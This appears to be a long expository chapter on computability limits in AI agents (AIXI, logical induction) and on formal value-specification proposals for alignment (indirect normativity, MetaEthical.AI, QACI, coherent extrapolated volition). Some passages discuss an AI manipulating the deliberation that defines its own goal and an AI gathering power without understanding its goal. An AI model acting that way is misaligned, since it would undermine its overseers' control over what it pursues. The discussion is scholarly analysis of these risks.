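Suppose a relief agency can install one of two water pumps, each controlled by a program. A pump is worth 1 if its program never stops, and 1 − 1/2ᵏ if it stops at step k. The agency can calculate each pump's value to any precision by running its program for long enough. If the first program stops at step 30 and the second is still running, the second pump is better. But while both are running, the agency can't tell whether the pumps are equally good or whether one program will stop first, making its pump slightly worse. No algorithm picks a best pump in every case of this kind.

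If the agency will accept a loss of 1/1000, the problem is easy. It runs both programs for ten steps, and if neither has stopped, it installs either pump, because any later stop would mean a loss of less than 1/1000.

Even without this tolerance, the best pump is limit computable. The agency can provisionally choose the first pump and switch if that pump's program stops first, because a stopped program proves that its pump is worse. The agency therefore changes its mind at most once.

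AIXI has no such proof. Its estimates of an act's value can rise and fall, and the size of their error is never known. If act A is better than act B, the errors eventually become too small to hide the difference, and A's estimate stays higher from then on. If the two values are exactly equal, the estimates may keep overtaking each other by ever smaller amounts, so that the agent's guess about which act is better never settles. Either choice would then be equally good, but the agent can't discover that the values are equal.

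Accepting a small loss solves this too. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the agent switches to another act only when it looks better than the current choice by more than 0.01. Eventually all the estimates come within 0.001 of the true values and stay there. After that, every switch brings a real gain of more than 0.008, so the agent can switch only finitely many times and ends up with an act within 0.012 of the best. Leike and Hutter achieve the same with a grid of rounded values. They add that the permitted loss can shrink towards zero over time, so settling for near-optimal acts loses little value.

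This guarantee resembles the one that let the foundation with 50 projects get within 1% of the best set, but that method stops and returns an answer, whereas this guarantee covers only the act the agent eventually settles on. Nobody can tell when the estimates have come within 0.001 of the truth, and at any moment the agent's current choice may be the worst available. Accepting larger losses does not always help either. Leike and Hutter construct a programming language for which no algorithm can keep AIXI's loss below one-ninth of the full scale.

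Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it can't guide practical research. Limit computability is a reasonable minimum for a research ideal, but it isn't enough for someone who has to decide about the drug by Friday.

### Neth's dilemma

The ministry's verdict also depended on the programming language, in which specifying the number twenty took ten extra bits. In a language where it takes twelve, the chance of harm falls to 1 in 4,097, the expected value becomes positive and the ministry should approve the drug. For any fixed number of steps, there is a language that makes all of AIXI's possible acts equally good.

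Critics object that the Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of language and that nobody can compute it. Defenders reply that the choice of language stops mattering as evidence accumulates and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders cannot rely on both replies.

The first reply works for the exact priors because any universal language can run a translator for any other. If the translator takes 100 bits, a string's prior in one language is at least about 2^(−100) times its prior in the other. So anything with positive probability under one prior also has positive probability under the other. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies that the predictions from two such priors almost surely converge.

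Neth's argument that approximations may not converge runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can only use an approximation that is itself computable.
2. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a program can produce. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 by constructing a contrary string like the one described above.
3. Different approximations can have different contrary strings, so one may rule out a sequence that another considers possible.
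4. The convergence theorem then no longer applies. By a more recent result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, the second approximation must give some positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

For example, one computable prior for the drug treats each patient's outcome as a fair coin toss between help and harm. Another gives half its probability to that hypothesis and half to the hypothesis that the drug helps everyone. After twenty successes, the chance of harm to the next patient is about 1 in 2 million under the second prior. Under the first it is still one half, and would be even after a million successes. Two ministries with the same values and evidence could therefore disagree about the drug forever if they started from these different priors.

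Nobody would offer the coin-toss prior as a serious approximation, which points to a limit of the argument. Neth treats the method of approximation as a black box and shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this assumes something about which computable patterns the world can contain, when the Solomonoff prior was supposed to need no such assumption. But the assumption may be mild, because producing a prior's contrary string requires running the prior itself. A well-designed prior with a lot of computing power might therefore rule out only patterns that take a great deal of computation to produce. This would be good enough for most practical purposes, but the prior would no longer be universal.

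Using more computing power over time doesn't avoid the problem. If an algorithm sets the schedule, the whole procedure is still a computable predictor, so it has its own contrary string.

Neth also considers someone who says that their real probabilities are the Solomonoff prior's and that the approximations only estimate them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold probabilities it could never represent or act on. A moral theorist can avoid this question by saying that the prior belongs to the criterion of rightness and the approximation to the decision procedure. But then the criterion needs one correct prior, and the choice of language matters again. Researchers who study agents with unlimited computing power in order to understand a problem, before looking for a practical method, don't need the approximations to agree.

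Subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses personal assumptions, can accept everything Neth says. On their view, however, "maximize expected value" no longer defines a single verdict function for ethics, because it needs the agent's starting point as an input, as reflective equilibrium does. Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that agreement in the long run is worth having, but even the exact priors may still disagree when any real decision has to be made.

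### Computable relatives of AIXI

Hutter proposed the first computable version of AIXI. *AIXItl* considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It follows the one with the highest reward estimate, counting only estimates it can prove are not exaggerated, so it also rules out good programs whose estimates it can't verify. Each decision takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ, and with programs of just 300 bits, 2ˡ is about 10^90. Wyeth and Hutter note that whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as l and t grow depends on the strength of its proof system. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, which also penalizes programs for running slowly. It is computable, but it assumes that simulating the world probably takes little computation.

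Veness and colleagues built the first version that ordinary computers could run. It replaces two parts of AIXI:

- **Planning.** With 4 possible acts, 16 possible responses and a horizon of ten steps, there are 64^10 possible futures, about 10^18. The program samples some of them and spends more samples on acts that look promising.
- **Prediction.** Instead of all programs, it mixes models that predict the next bit from a fixed number of recent bits, and gives simpler models more weight.

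The same program learned several small games, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on this agent, concludes that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". That is fair if generality means learning different games without redesign, but unlike AIXI, the agent can't learn every computable pattern. For example, it can't learn that a promise still matters years later unless something in its recent observations reflects the promise.

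Later work has mostly changed how the ideal agent plans. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible plans. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) presents it as a way to approximate AIXI by learning. In its universal form, Self-AIXI still needs the uncomputable mixture of all programs.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the world and instead directly predicts the total reward that would follow each act. It usually chooses the act with the highest predicted reward and otherwise acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that if AIQI's candidate predictors include the correct one, its expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. Including the correct predictor is hard because the correct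 prediction depends on what the agent itself will do. One solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses such oracles, for agents that have to predict one another. Kim and Lee tested a computable approximation of AIQI, but their proof is about the ideal agent.

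A moral agent could satisfy AIQI's guarantee and still do terrible things. The guarantee compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present situation, so an agent that has destroyed everything of value meets it, because it can do no better from then on. AIQI also acts at random in a fixed share of its decisions, so it will sooner or later try something terrible if such an act is available. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from what it learns, but it is deterministic, and Kim and Lee cite a proof that no deterministic agent can have the guarantee for margins below a quarter of the scale.

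AIXI also has trouble modeling other agents like itself. It assumes that a program generates its world, and since AIXI is uncomputable, no program can generate a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework in which an agent can treat itself and similar agents as parts of the world. This matters for any moral theory that depends on what would happen if everyone reasoned the same way.

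*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, concludes that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. It compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. The report also suggests that training a large model to predict internet text is a limited form of Solomonoff's method, because a good predictor has to find short descriptions of its data, and that adding search and planning would give something like AIXI. It calls these arguments incomplete and says that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. A language model has no explicit prior. Its predictions depend on its training data and design, and nobody can list the hypotheses it rules out.

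## Values defined by a program that no one can run

AIXI takes its utility function as given, so even an agent with unlimited computing power needs someone to tell it what is good. Nobody can write down everything that people value. Some researchers have therefore tried to define values as the output of a program, and to have an AI pursue whatever that output would be. The AI could learn something about the output without running the program, just as anyone can see that 7,318 × 9,426 is even and close to 70 million without multiplying it out.

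### Morality as a fixed computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, argued in 2008 that morality is something like a computation. He compared it to counting pebbles arranged in a rectangle, with 19 on one side and 103 on the other. Someone who has seen the rectangle can go home and work out that it contains 1,957 pebbles without looking at it again. Similarly, someone who sees a slave being whipped may realize only later, after imagining being the slave, that slavery is wrong. Both people had all the information they needed at the start, but they took time to work out the answer.

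The comparison also explains how a person or a whole society can give the wrong answer to a moral question. If a cosmic ray makes a calculator display 1,959, the product is still 1,957, because the question was about multiplication and not about that calculator. Two people who disagree about a moral question may be like two people who disagree about which wire to cut to disarm a bomb, where one of them has reasoned badly or misunderstood the wiring. But they may also be using the same moral word for two different computations, and then they have no shared answer to find. This is a serious possibility, since different starting points usually led to different equilibria in Freivogel's simulations.

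On Yudkowsky's view, morality is a function, defined by a program, that takes in the state of the world and returns a verdict such as "cut the green wire". Even a short program can have an output that nobody will ever see. Yudkowsky mentions a simple computing machine that he could describe aloud in ten seconds but that would run for about 2.5 × 10^2879 steps before stopping. So a person could know the moral program exactly and still not know its verdicts. We can't learn from this comparison what the program is, however, and an AI would need to be given one.

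### A simulated person's long deliberation

Nick Bostrom's term *indirect normativity* refers to giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would determine the goal. For example, *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good I would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a definition precise enough to put into code. In outline, it works like this:

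1. Specify a particular person mathematically, either by hand, which would take a great deal of neuroscience, or by having an AI infer the specification from observations.
2. Simulate that person in a virtual environment with powerful computers and an extremely long time to think.
3. Let the person work out what is good, perhaps with the help of other simulated minds.
4. When the person enters a utility function at a virtual terminal, take that function as the AI's goal.

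If the deliberation ever ends, its output is computable for the same reason that the answer to a single yes-or-no question is. But simulating the deliberation would take far too much computation.

Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

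One early reader asked how intelligent the simulated person has to be, since an unintelligent person would fail and nobody knows where the threshold lies. Another compared the plan to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon where people would work on the problem. Defenders answered that nobody has to build the simulation, because the AI only has to reason about what the simulation would output. But an AI might use enormous resources to improve its estimate.

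Readers also worried that the AI might influence its own goal. It cannot do so directly if the simulation takes no input from it. But the simulated person may still want to predict what the AI would do with each possible answer, because it would be reckless to choose a goal without considering how the AI would pursue it. The AI might then behave in ways that encourage an answer that is easy to satisfy.

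### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku objects that Christiano's method simulates a whole person, with all their biases. After a long time in such strange circumstances, the person might be no wiser, or might have gone subtly insane. In MetaEthical.AI, Ku instead tries to isolate the part of a person that reasons about values. The project's 2019 introduction, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. A causal model specifies how each event depends on others, and so what would happen if something were different.

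Ku wrote the definition as code, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines its steps:

1. Find the decision algorithm that each brain implements. The algorithm has beliefs and preferences, including higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. Its steps have to match the brain's. If a brain state corresponds to wanting tea and the algorithm's next step is to fill the kettle, the brain's next state has to correspond to filling the kettle. The program favours algorithms that compress the brain's workings well, explain a lot of them, have coherent beliefs and pursue their preferences effectively.
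2. Derive each person's idealized values. The program simulates every way the person could go on from here and combines the values they would end up with. A possible continuation gets more weight if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's higher-order standards, and if it changes the person little in other respects.
3. Translate these values into preferences about events in the world, so that the program can compare the values of people who think in different concepts.
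4. Combine everyone's preferences with a social welfare function, which picks a compromise that Ku compares to a centre of gravity.

Ku calls a change in a person's values a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying that person's own higher-order standards. For example, suppose a smoker would rather not have desires that only addiction sustains. A future in which she loses the desire to smoke by following that standard counts for more than one in which she loses it through a head injury. Ku gave this definition in reply to a critic who said that one person's bias may be another's taste. The program can apply it only if people have such standards and the program can find them. Another critic suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that some of those games reward people for refusing to reconsider.

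Armstrong and Mindermann's result about values and mistakes left open whether a complete model of a brain would help. In Ku's program, such a model helps only when combined with a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was needed. The matching condition rules out explanations that don't fit the brain's inner workings. The normative assumption is a preference for effective algorithms, which counts against an explanation in which Ann wants fruit but always picks the opposite of what she wants.

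A reader pointed out that in the first version, the last step only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have the program rank lotteries as well. The same reader noted that the compromise depends on how the program divides up outcomes. If it splits one outcome into two that everyone considers equivalent, disagreements about that outcome may get more weight.

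### How far "computable" is from "usable"

Another reader suspected that nobody knows how to compute parts of the program. Ku replied that Kolmogorov complexity was the only uncomputable part Ku knew of, and that a finite approximation could replace it. Ku wrote that the rest should be computable, though its complexity "may be super-duper exponentially exponential".

A toy brain shows why so much computation is needed. With ten neurons that are each either on or off, it has 1,024 possible states, and there are 2^1024 ways, or about 10^308, to match each state with one of two decision states. With 20 neurons, the number of ways has more than 315,000 digits. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A clever search could skip most of the possibilities, but Ku's definition also requires the brain's responses to all possible inputs.

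The finite approximation might consider only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time, and so overestimate the complexity of some outputs. If two decision algorithms fit a brain almost equally well, raising those limits could change which one the approximation selects, and therefore which values it attributes to the person. As the limits rise, the complexity estimates can only fall, and they eventually stop falling because they are whole numbers, but no algorithm can determine in general when they have stopped.

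Errors in the program are also hard to find because nobody can run all of it. Ku had automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, and remarked that code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on current machines. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor, but one misplaced minus sign could reverse everyone's values.

Ku doesn't expect a real AI to run the program. A scaled-down version would use heuristics and ordinary data about people, but Ku thinks it would still need an accurate concept of what it was approximating. So the program is a criterion, and the AI would need a separate decision procedure.

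### Choosing without knowing the output

No AI could predict the result of a very long deliberation exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, argued in a discussion with Christiano that it is also hard to define a valid "approximate prediction" without having specified the goal in some other way. For example, two predicted utility functions may agree about everything except whether the suffering of insects matters. Whether this difference is a small error depends on how much insects matter, which is something the deliberation was supposed to determine.

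Christiano replied that the AI should choose the action with the highest expected utility, given its uncertainty about the utility function, rather than predict the function and act on the prediction. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to dam a river. It estimates a 70% chance that the simulated person would care only about the effects on people and score the dam at 0.7, and a 30% chance that the person would also care about the river's wildlife and score the dam at 0.1. Leaving the river alone scores 0.6 either way. The dam scores higher under the most likely utility function, but its expected score is only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52, so the AI leaves the river alone.

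This is a good answer to Kosoy's first objection. The possible utility functions determine how much each error matters, so nobody has to define closeness separately. But the answer now depends on where the 70% comes from.

Kosoy doubted that an AI could assign good probabilities to the answers to such questions. She argued that people's intuitions about mathematics come from experience with statements that have short proofs or refutations, and would be very unreliable for arbitrary statements. Christiano gave an example in which a complete definition doesn't help. Someone may object to any text with a hidden message in it, but if the message is well hidden, an AI can't distinguish the text from a harmless one.

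Christiano agreed that nobody could train a near-optimal predictor of a very elaborate deliberation, and this made him pessimistic about such abstract goals. But he thought that a person could still try to maximize the result to the best of their abilities, and that this would be good enough. The AI would need to be highly competent only at tasks useful for almost any goal, such as gathering resources. This is plausible while the AI can keep its options open, as it does when it leaves the river alone. But gathering resources can do permanent damage. Before the AI clears a forest to build a power station, for example, it needs to know how much the forest matters.

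Kosoy preferred to infer a utility function directly from a model of the person, treating many mistakes as the result of too little time to think. Someone might choose a homeopathic remedy in a hurry, but conventional medicine after working out which treatment is effective. The best explanation is that the person wants to get well, and an AI could infer this without simulating a long deliberation. Christiano asked how this would work for a committee that hasn't yet found a good compromise. He saw no way to infer the compromise from past decisions except by working out how the committee would deliberate.

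### Probabilities for mathematical facts

The 70% in the example is an unusual kind of probability, because the output of a fully specified program is a mathematical fact. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction* why standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such facts. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

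No algorithm can meet this standard. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider ways of assigning probabilities to all statements of arithmetic that give every provable statement probability 1 and add correctly for incompatible statements. If an algorithm could compute such probabilities, another could go through the statements in order and accept either each statement or its negation, choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two always does, and calculating the probabilities precisely enough will identify one. The accepted statements would form a computable, consistent theory of arithmetic that settles every question, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

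These probabilities are at best limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges on the true value. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice because nobody ever knows how large the error in an estimate is.

Garrabrant and colleagues drop the requirement that a reasoner already know everything it could prove. In their theory of *logical induction*, the reasoner's probability for a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a slow process proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's current prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading program that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

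Among other things, this condition implies that every price in a logical inductor eventually converges. If the price of a share kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one share each time it was cheap and sell it each time it was expensive. The trader would make at least 20 cents per round without ever risking more than the price of one share, so its gains would have no limit, which the condition rules out. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability.

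A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one:

1. List every polynomial-time trader, by listing every pair of a program and a time limit.
2. On day n, combine the first n traders into one firm. Give each a range of fixed budgets, and give later traders and larger budgets less weight, so that the firm's total possible loss is limited.
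3. Search for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever statements turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

Over all days, the firm can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If any single trader could exploit these prices, the firm could too, so no trader can.

The brute-force search on each day always ends, but it has to check each set of candidate prices against every combination of true and false for the statements the firm trades in, and 300 statements have about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" and don't give an overall running time, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

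There is also no general way to calculate how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose an algorithm could name, for any statement and any level below $1, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. We could then determine whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a level that the price fails to exceed at some point after the named day. If the statement isn't provable, its price stays below some level short of $1, so one of the searches always succeeds. But no algorithm can determine provability in general, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

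The condition also permits bad prices on any finite number of days. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million years with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor.

The guarantee about final prices adds little for an AI with Christiano's goal, because if the simulated deliberation ever ends, one could also learn its result by running it to the end. The AI needs a good estimate of one particular program's result much earlier, but the guarantees about early learning concern endless series of similar questions. The AI might learn a lot from many short deliberations whose results it can check, but no theorem guarantees how well these lessons carry over to the one long deliberation that defines its goal. Logical induction is more promising where similar questions keep coming up. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using it to estimate whether another program will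 cooperate while the search for a proof continues.

### Questions that an AI could answer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on alignment, pointed out soon after Christiano's proposal that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. Designing factories or winning elections doesn't require estimating what a simulated person would conclude after a million years, so the AI could act very effectively with very little information about what it was supposed to achieve.

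Christiano came to regard this as a basic concern about his 2012 definition. About a decade later, while working on ways to get AI systems to report what they know, he proposed a definition built from easier questions. Some require simple predictions about people, and others require predictions about the future that any AI capable of seeking power should be able to make.

In the new version, the people whose judgement counts live in the real world under the protection of their AI. Someone today might trust the judgement she will have after a week of rest and study. That later person can pass the decision on to another, and so on. The people at the end of the chain say what they want their future to be like, and the AI looks for a course of action that would put it in a position to provide that.

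Wei Dai objected that the chain might lead to a person in a future that the AI considers very unlikely. The AI doesn't need accurate predictions about unlikely futures to gain power, so it may not have them. Christiano replied that he wanted the people in the chain to be as similar as possible to those who would really exist, partly because very different people would be hard for an AI to predict.

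He acknowledged another problem that he didn't know how to solve. People late in the chain may regret something in their past. If they report this, the AI will prefer a different future and they will never exist, so they have a reason to claim that all is well.

The later definition is easier to use partly because it is less ambitious. In 2012, Christiano wanted code that would produce the right utility if run for long enough. The later definition relies on the AI's answers to questions, so it is only as good as the methods for getting honest answers.

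### QACI

Orthogonal, an alignment research organization, returned to the original ambition of writing down a formal goal that would lead to good outcomes. It also planned to design an AI that would pursue whatever formal goal it was given. Its best candidate for the goal was QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual intervals.

Ku's program needs a model of a brain, but QACI only needs to locate two computer files, a question and a person's answer to it. The AI's goal then depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, define this roughly as follows:

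1. Consider every universe that a program could generate, including quantum ones.
2. Search each universe for the question file, using programs that can extract a file from the state of the world and put another in its place. Simpler and faster programs get more weight.
3. Replace the question with a request for a good way to score the AI's actions, and let the universe continue.
4. Find the answer file, read it as mathematics and use it to score the actions. The answer may include further questions to ask in the same way, so a short session with one person can start a very long deliberation.
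5. Combine the scores from all the places where the search found the files, perhaps by averaging them.

A signature of 2^31 bits (about 268 megabytes) identifies the genuine answer. The AI then makes its best guess at a high-scoring action, so it has the same uncertainty about an unknown output as an AI with Christiano's goal.

QACI is harder to compute than a deliberation that is certain to end. Leake and Persson suggest a measure of simplicity that also penalizes running time, which an algorithm could calculate to any precision. But their definition allows only extraction and replacement programs that stop on every input, and no algorithm can identify all such programs.

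In a discussion of its plan, Orthogonal said it chose files because it considers locating data with a causal connection to a person easier than defining "diamond" in a way that would still work if our understanding of physics changed. The drawback is that the person who answers has complete control over the goal, so if that person wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would pursue that goal.

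## Reflection that has no last step

Christiano's simulated person eventually enters an answer at a terminal. On another view, the right answer to a moral question is whatever we would accept if we went on reflecting without limit. Part of this view's appeal is that any fixed stopping point seems arbitrary, because one more year of thought might expose a mistake.

To make the view precise, take a moral question q and write vₙ(q) for the verdict people reach after n stages of reflection, where a stage might be a day or a century. The right verdict is then the limit,

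v(q) = lim vₙ(q) as n → ∞.

For a yes-or-no question, this limit exists only if the verdict stops changing at some stage. Suppose also that a program could simulate each stage, however slowly.

Sometimes the verdict settles and we can tell when it has. If the answer depends on a finite list of considerations, for example, reflection is finished once people have worked through the list. A program can run the reflection up to that point and stop, so the verdict is computable.

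In other cases the verdict settles but we can't tell at any stage that it has, which makes the verdict function limit computable but perhaps not computable. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, describes such problems as solved in the limit by an endless series of guesses. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, points out that someone who always trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and ends up right, but is never sure of being right. He also proved that these procedures can answer exactly the questions that an ordinary program could answer if it could look up which programs halt.

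The verdict may also never settle. If people alternate between "yes" and "no" forever, there is no limit and the theory gives no verdict. An extra rule could supply one. Welch (2014), in *Discrete Transfinite Computation*, describes machines on which a value that switches between 0 and 1 infinitely often counts as 0. The moral equivalent might be that an act is forbidden unless people eventually settle on permitting it. But this rule answers some questions that are not even limit computable, and choosing "forbidden" as the default is a moral judgement that didn't come from the reflection.

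No general test can determine whether a process of reflection will settle. Suppose a watcher program reads the text of any reflection program and keeps guessing, without end, whether its verdict will settle. We can write a reflection program that runs the watcher on the program's own text, reversing its verdict each time the guess is "will settle" and keeping it each time the guess is "won't settle". If the guesses are "will settle" from some point on, the verdict keeps changing forever, and if they are "won't settle" from some point on, the verdict never changes again. So the watcher's guesses can't converge on the right answer for this program.

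### An endless search for a counterexample

Suppose a committee considers the principle that an act is permissible if everyone it affects has freely consented. The committee goes through an endless numbered list of possible cases, such as someone who consents to lifelong slavery. We assume that a finite amount of thought shows whether each case refutes the principle. The committee's verdict on the principle is "yes" until it finds a counterexample and "no" forever after.

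Like the test for machines that never break a promise, this procedure is always correct in the limit, but checking more cases never confirms a "yes". The verdict is right from the start if there is no counterexample. If the first counterexample is case 40 million, the verdict is wrong for 39,999,999 stages and right from then on. *Hypercomputation* (2012) describes a mathematical example, a machine that checks whether each even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes and changes its answer to "no" if it finds one that isn't.

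The committee might also become certain of "yes" by finding a general argument that no case could refute the principle. But no sound method can produce such an argument for every true principle of this kind. Some principles concern what a machine will never do, and a method that proved all the true ones would solve the halting problem.

### What a bound would add

The committee changes its verdict at most once. Putnam also studied procedures with a fixed limit on the number of changes. Such a limit shows that a verdict is final only once the procedure has used all its changes. If a woman knew that she would change her mind about capital punishment at most three times, she could be certain after the third change, but after the second she might never find out whether a third was coming. A limit on changes also doesn't make the verdicts computable, since a single permitted change is enough to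 encode the halting problem.

*Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class* (2014) defines a looser kind of bound. The guesser keeps a counter that can never rise and must fall with every change of mind. The counter may start at an infinite value, so the guesser doesn't have to name a number until the first change. A committee could begin without naming a limit, find a counterexample, notice that the principle has twelve clauses to repair, and then commit to at most twelve more changes.

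A rate of convergence would be much more useful, meaning an algorithm that gives, for each question, a stage after which the verdict will not change. We could then run the reflection up to that stage and read off the answer, so the verdict function would be computable. If the function is uncomputable, no such algorithm exists. The definition of a limit requires only that there be a last change and doesn't specify when it happens.

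A verdict that has gone unchanged for a long time may still change. If it changes at stages 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each period without a change is ten times as long as the one before, so people have the most reason to feel confident just before they change their minds again.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which suggests that a powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. The extrapolation also covers changes in values. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies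 killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his extrapolated volition does not include the killing.

Yudkowsky names three quantities that affect how far to trust an extrapolation, and calls them provisional:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The cause may be real randomness, missing information or a calculation that is too hard.
- **Muddle** is inconsistency, as when Fred would want a banana only if he didn't get one.
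- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. It should also require much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

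Later in the essay, Yudkowsky gives less weight to the rules about how much agreement the AI needs. He now sees the extrapolation as a first version that humanity's volition could replace with something better, and he worries that requiring broad compromise would make it too hard to replace. He also accepts that different starting points might lead to different self-consistent results, as long as the future is a nice place to live.

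These precautions only deal with disorder that the AI can detect. A verdict could look settled as far as the AI has extrapolated but reverse further on. Spread and muddle would then both seem low, and the AI would act. Yudkowsky considers adding a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and approves or rejects it. But such a judge might veto a moral improvement. Yudkowsky points out that many people in 1800, including abolitionists disgusted by interracial marriage, would have been horrified by the America of 2000.

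Much recent writing on alignment avoids relying on an endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to anything coherent, and aims to help many people pursue different goals. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's standard requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any goal requires them and that people can check some of them today. This minimum is much easier to apply than Yudkowsky's standard, but it leaves most moral questions open. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticizes giving an idealized volition precedence over people's present values, even if that volition is only a limit that nobody can reach.

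### Many ways to reflect

In the notation so far, each question has a single sequence of verdicts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was attracted to the view that a person's idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for that person, came to doubt that anyone has only one idealized version. The order of a person's experiences may affect what they come to value. One version of a man might read a persuasive novel about egoism before spending years as a nurse, and another might read it afterwards. Both end up with the same information, but perhaps only one is an egoist. If idealized attitudes determine what is valuable, we can't say that either version is wrong about value.

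So someone has to specify which way of reflecting counts, and Carlsmith finds problems with each option. Requiring full information is not enough, because a fully informed person still has to weigh conflicting values. Using the method the person endorses now would make their present views about method immune to correction, and people are often torn about methods. Using the method they would endorse after ideal reflection is circular and rules out very little, since a process that brainwashed someone into caring only about paperclips would probably also leave them approving of the process.

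Carlsmith is also drawn to reflection without limit. If someone proposes to define his values by what ten copies of him would conclude in a thousand years, he asks why not use a hundred copies and a billion years, with more copies to check every step. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

Each method and order of reflection therefore has its own sequence and, if it settles, its own limit. In Freivogel's small-scale simulations, agents could reach several different equilibria from one starting point. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that today's moral agreement is weak evidence that the limits agree. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Even if AI ran billions of simulated reflections for each person, each lasting millions of years, people's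 views might still not converge.

The comparison with walking assumes that reflection has no common destination. If reflection is more like checking arithmetic, people's views should converge as they reflect for longer. Forethought accepts that AI may well remove many factual disagreements and plain errors of reasoning, but doubts that this will be enough for views to converge.

### Settling for the wrong reason

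Even if reflection ends, it may end with bad values. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Stuart Armstrong points out that reflective equilibrium has a self-referential stopping rule. People stop when their morality no longer gives them any reason to change it, and this test doesn't depend on the values they started with.

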